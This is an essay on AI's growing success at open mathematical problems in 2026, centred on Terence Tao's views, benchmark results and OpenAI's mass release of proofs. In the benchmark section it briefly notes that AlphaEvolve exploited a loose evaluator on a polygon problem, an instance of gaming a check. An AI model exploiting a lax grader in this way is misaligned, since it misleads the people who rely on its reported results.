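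The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarizes the wiki's warnings about how to read its entries. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Some are among the hardest in mathematics, while others are side remarks that nobody seriously studied. A problem may therefore have stayed open for 50 years because no one tried to solve it. A literature search can miss an existing solution, as happened with Problem 333. People also rarely report failures, so a success rate can't be calculated from the list of successes.

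In a follow-up post, Tao wrote that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection, since a person can run an automatic method on hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, and it will solve the easy ones. On harder problems, people still planned the overall strategy while AI handled particular calculations or parts of the proof. In January 2026, he estimated that only 1 or 2 percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help.

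### Successes and attempts

Tao's estimate shows why the number of attempts matters. A tool that solves one or two percent of 700 open problems produces between 7 and 14 solutions, enough for months of announcements. Someone who heard only the announcements could not tell it from a tool that solves nearly everything it tries.

Google DeepMind has reported its attempts as well as its successes. In January 2026, a team it led ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The rate for new solutions was about 0.6%, somewhat below Tao's estimate, which covered all AI tools together rather than one system. Too few experts were available to read hundreds of candidate proofs, so the team had AI discard most of them first.

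In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reviewed the nine, which are formal statements from seven problems. Each Lean proof was correct, but it was uncertain how much of Erdős's question the proof had answered. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems. In a fifth, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent had settled two of the three parts of a sixth and only a variant of the seventh, and both problems remained open.

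Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a test to address the shortcomings Tao had listed in his lecture. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of his site as a benchmark because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For this test, he chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. One of them is the polygon question on which AlphaEvolve had exploited a loose evaluator. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help or internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Only a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation counted.

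A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. Scoring 3% on these problems is far more impressive than scoring 2.5% on DeepMind's set, because Bloom accepted only questions whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

The same model disproved a third conjecture, but the result did not count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The conjecture, problem 1, dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, and says that if such a set has n elements and its largest is N, then N is at least some fixed positive multiple of 2ⁿ. Powers of 2 give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such multiple exists, because for any ε > 0 some of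 these sets have N ≤ ε2ⁿ. This is a greater mathematical achievement than most results that do count, but leaving it out was correct, since a benchmark that relaxes its limit for impressive answers no longer compares models fairly.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and reported them separately. These attempts brought the number of resolved conjectures to five. The model resolved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. A company that published only the five proofs and their individual costs would have led readers to underestimate the price by a factor of at least 30 without saying anything false.

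### The count in late 2026

When Quanta Magazine's article appeared in August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. The 565 include every problem that people solved without AI, many of them long before the site existed, so the figure does not measure what AI has done. Quanta also reported that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős community to get on with his own work.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from all fields of mathematics. Two days later, Retraction Watch reported that the company had withdrawn some of the papers (cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The 68 conjectures are a better guide, because Bloom fixed the list beforehand. Epoch AI (2026) counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and had counted 17 by 29 October.

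## Solving problems versus understanding them

In a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's release, Tao disputed the assumption, implicit in any count of solved problems, that solutions are what mathematicians want. He had planned the talk more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but he writes in the accompanying blog post, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), that recent events changed it significantly.

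### The argument of "Math 2.0"

Tao's lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), start from what he calls proof scarcity. Solving an open problem used to be difficult and rare, and often took a great deal of human expertise. Journals, prizes and hiring developed around that fact. Solving problems was only a proxy for other goals, but a fairly accurate one, and Tao had explained why in his August essay. A mathematician who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique. Other researchers then took up the technique, students learned it, and textbooks followed.

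AI companies put mathematics first because it has a combination of features that most other work lacks. Mathematicians disagree about which problems are interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Proofs need no laboratory, and much of the literature is available in digital form for training. In November Tao told a Harvard audience that mathematics is one of the hardest subjects for people but "almost the easiest task for AI", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

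The result is an abundance of proofs. Someone with enough computing power and a leading model can now solve many problems that experts used to consider difficult, increasingly often without special expertise. Tao cautions that AI ability is very uneven, and inadequate on some tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. He adds that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even after massive computation.

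Tao concludes that the old proxy now misleads, and that pursuing solutions alone does active harm. An abundance of proofs doesn't imply this by itself, since everything else could increase along with them. The August essay explains the conclusion by splitting problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating the result into the standard theory of its field. AI greatly speeds up the first two stages but not the last two, so proofs pile up in between, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". He considers the final stage the slowest and the most valuable. AI depends on it too, because the models train on theories that people have already worked into good form.

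Tao expects AI's writing to improve, which would clear some of the backlog. But he thinks a proof can be too polished. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and polishing removes these signs. His essay reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by working through such papers. As a rule of thumb, he thinks authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

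At Harvard, Tao suggested using AI to summarize existing arguments and to produce rich data sets. He compared current mathematics to medicine that relied only on case studies. With AI, mathematicians could test one method on a thousand problems to see where it works, as in a drug trial. Without AI, that would take "a thousand grad students". His team did something close to this with AlphaEvolve, on a smaller scale. In his own work, he leaves most coding and literature searches to AI and does the mathematics himself.

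### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. On 3 September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mathstodon that this problem had been on track to become a success story for AI assistance, with the tools helping to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now feared a mostly AI-generated solution that would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that the answer itself has little direct use because computer simulation of fluids is already mature.

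Five days later, on 7 September, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released such a solution, a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with an outside force acting on the fluid. The next day OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes, also with an outside force. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe a wider debate over how to divide the credit between people and machines. Both essays are among the many guest posts Tao's blog has carried since September, and they give their authors' views rather than his.

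In another guest post, *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) cites reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost in the millions. He accuses AI companies of taking in unpublished work from mathematicians who are their customers, then competing against them with models that the public can't use. He is a party to the dispute, so his account needs some caution. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote, without naming anyone, that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project reaches its full potential.

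### The October papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October is a partial test of Tao's claim that most frontier problems remain unsolved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them (9%). OpenAI claimed complete solutions to about 234 problems (63% of the 372, or 6% of the original list), so Tao's claim held for this list. However, each result took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so the figures do not show what a massive effort on the remaining problems would achieve.

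The results were also uneven across fields. The Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that the release claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. But Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed* that the release made "barely a dent" in the central problems of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures about number theory.

Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Two weeks later, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited volunteers to rewrite the papers because they can be hard to understand and can lack citations. Tao had predicted this backlog in August. He himself complained that the release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and could discourage people from sharing the problems they hope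 to work on, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranks three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first is a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. They relied heavily on AI, but the paper is readable and has a Lean version. The second is the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its general strategy is clear, but it still needs a properly written proof.

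The last and most famous result was a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had obtained using an internal AI model. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a family of functions that encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof existed only as an enormous Lean file. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though he thought having a human author to ask would help.

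A month earlier, Buckmaster had imagined almost exactly this case. He wrote that a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make thousands of conditional theorems unconditional, but mathematicians would still not know why the hypothesis is true. Such a big gain is hard to reconcile with Tao's August position that a proof nobody understands is incomplete. Since Tao himself calls the Lean file a proof, his position makes more sense as a rule about what mathematicians should publish and reward than as a claim about what they know.

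The Euler paper shows that people can use AI heavily and still produce a readable proof. The size of the backlog depends partly on whether the people who run the models also do the writing.

### The Fields medalists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration, which Tao signed and posted on his blog. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) accepts that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but argues that AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as benchmarks. Famous problems used to serve as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which a community would then study and simplify. Companies now often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or adequate credit to earlier work. The signatories fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile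 ground" and disrupt the way mathematicians pass ideas on to each other and to students.

The declaration names no company and lists no demands. It says only that mathematicians, AI companies and society must address these issues urgently. By comparison, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which Tao recommends in his August essay, makes 23 specific recommendations, including disclosure of AI use and proper attribution. Tao regretted that the medalists had no time for similar consultation. The haste is understandable, but a company that wanted to comply would have trouble working out what to do.

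OpenAI published its 372 results less than four weeks later. In the announcement, reproduced in Marcus's *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the company said that it had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI and drawn on its advice. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) disputes that this gives the release any legitimacy, pointing out that the advisory group had opened its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The association also objects that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds that complaint absurd and imagines G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those new identities. Aaronson still wants mathematicians to press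 AI companies to behave better.

### Are good problems running out?

Tao objects to mass solving partly because he thinks good problems are scarce. On 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that AI is mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". He acknowledged that this sounds odd, since anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding a very remote digit of pi, but replied that a country surrounded by ocean can still run short of drinking water. Most possible problems are too easy or too hard to teach anyone anything, or have no connection to other questions.

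Going by the October figures, the supply of open problems is far from exhausted, because more than 90% of a list of major problems remained unsolved. Tao's warning about information is more convincing. In the same thread, he wrote that there is no clear boundary between the problems AI can and can't solve, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't disclose their failures or methods. A student choosing a thesis topic therefore can't tell whether a model will solve it next month. The safest response is to keep promising ideas private, which Tao fears would reverse centuries of open science.

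Calegari, a number theorist, is more optimistic about what a solution does to a field. He sees a field's central problems as just the natural boundaries of current understanding, and solving them as the first step to new questions. He compares the October release to the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though one missing case took another two decades. Rich questions remained, and mathematicians such as Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon worked on a revised proof. But Calegari admits that interest in the subject cooled once the famous problem was solved. His example therefore supports both Tao's fear and his own optimism, and which proves right will depend on whether anyone stays to do the later work.

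Calegari therefore wants mathematicians to focus on their own institutions. He argues that they have far more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies, and that they should offer jobs to people who revisit and explain solved problems. The declaration of 11 September focuses more on the companies, but Tao had already asked mathematicians in his August essay to care less about who solves a problem first and more about exposition and refereeing. Measuring such work is harder. One proposal, from the mathematics video maker Grant Sanderson in *If math is more than proof* (2026), is to give academic credit for original "motivated explanations". That could help, although a hiring committee that counted explanations would create another proxy for people and AI models to exploit.

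### Too many proofs or too few readers

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, raises a different objection in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026). He says the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond fast calculation or arguments a strong researcher would already understand. If he is right, the proofs are valuable, but there are too few people to study them. He imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year studying one set of AI-generated ideas with AI's help. At a year per result, the October release alone would occupy 372 groups for a year. Sahai accepts that his plan requires many more mathematicians, but a model can produce another such release long before universities can train them.

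Sahai agrees with Tao that people must understand the results, and he gives a practical reason. Suppose an AI system designs a fusion power plant on principles no human had conceived of. A theorem can guarantee the plant's safety only within a mathematical model, and someone has to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai calls it a serious position that AI should make that judgement too, but he rejects it because people would lose control over decisions of enormous consequence.

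That reply is the most serious challenge to Tao. He said in November that AI still can't write a good textbook, but better models may soon change that. If they can also explain, simplify and apply one another's proofs, mathematics could keep advancing even with a large backlog of results that no person has read. Tao's argument would then rest entirely on the view that human understanding is the purpose of mathematics. Better AI can't refute that view, but people who mainly want the applications have less reason to share it.

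### What Tao has revised and what he has kept

Tao's assessment of AI's ability changed quickly during 2026. In April he told Quanta Magazine that 2025 was when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". In the August essay he asked readers only to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI would soon be able to do a reasonable share of research. He described proof abundance there as still to come, but in October he wrote that it had begun.

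Tao has also changed his mind about the value of breadth, which he praised in AlphaEvolve in 2025. He now thinks that solving open problems systematically threatens the supply of them. The two views are compatible, since the earlier tools left most of the difficult problems to people.

Tao's emphasis on understanding appears to predate AI's success at solving problems. His August essay refers back to his 2007 article "What is good mathematics?", which already discussed how the goals of mathematics support one another. The essay also quotes William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly. Tao concedes that his profession made only the first of his five stages, finding proofs, an explicit goal. He still demands that companies report their failures.

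Tao's 2025 verdict that AlphaEvolve finds results already within reach of standard ideas does not apply to the newer systems. AlphaEvolve searched for constructions, whereas only 21% of the October results are counterexamples and most of the others are general proofs. Calegari sees "some tremendous ideas" in the October papers, and his praise is more credible because he also calls the papers atrociously written and says that some are wrong. Even the medalists' declaration uses the phrase "AI-conceived ideas".

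The results still vary in conceptual novelty. Tao notes that the November proof for Navier–Stokes follows one of the routes experts had expected, by computing an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. The novelty of the Riemann proof is harder to judge. After a very early look, Tao wrote that it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. That indicates which existing mathematics the proof draws on, but not whether combining it took a new idea.
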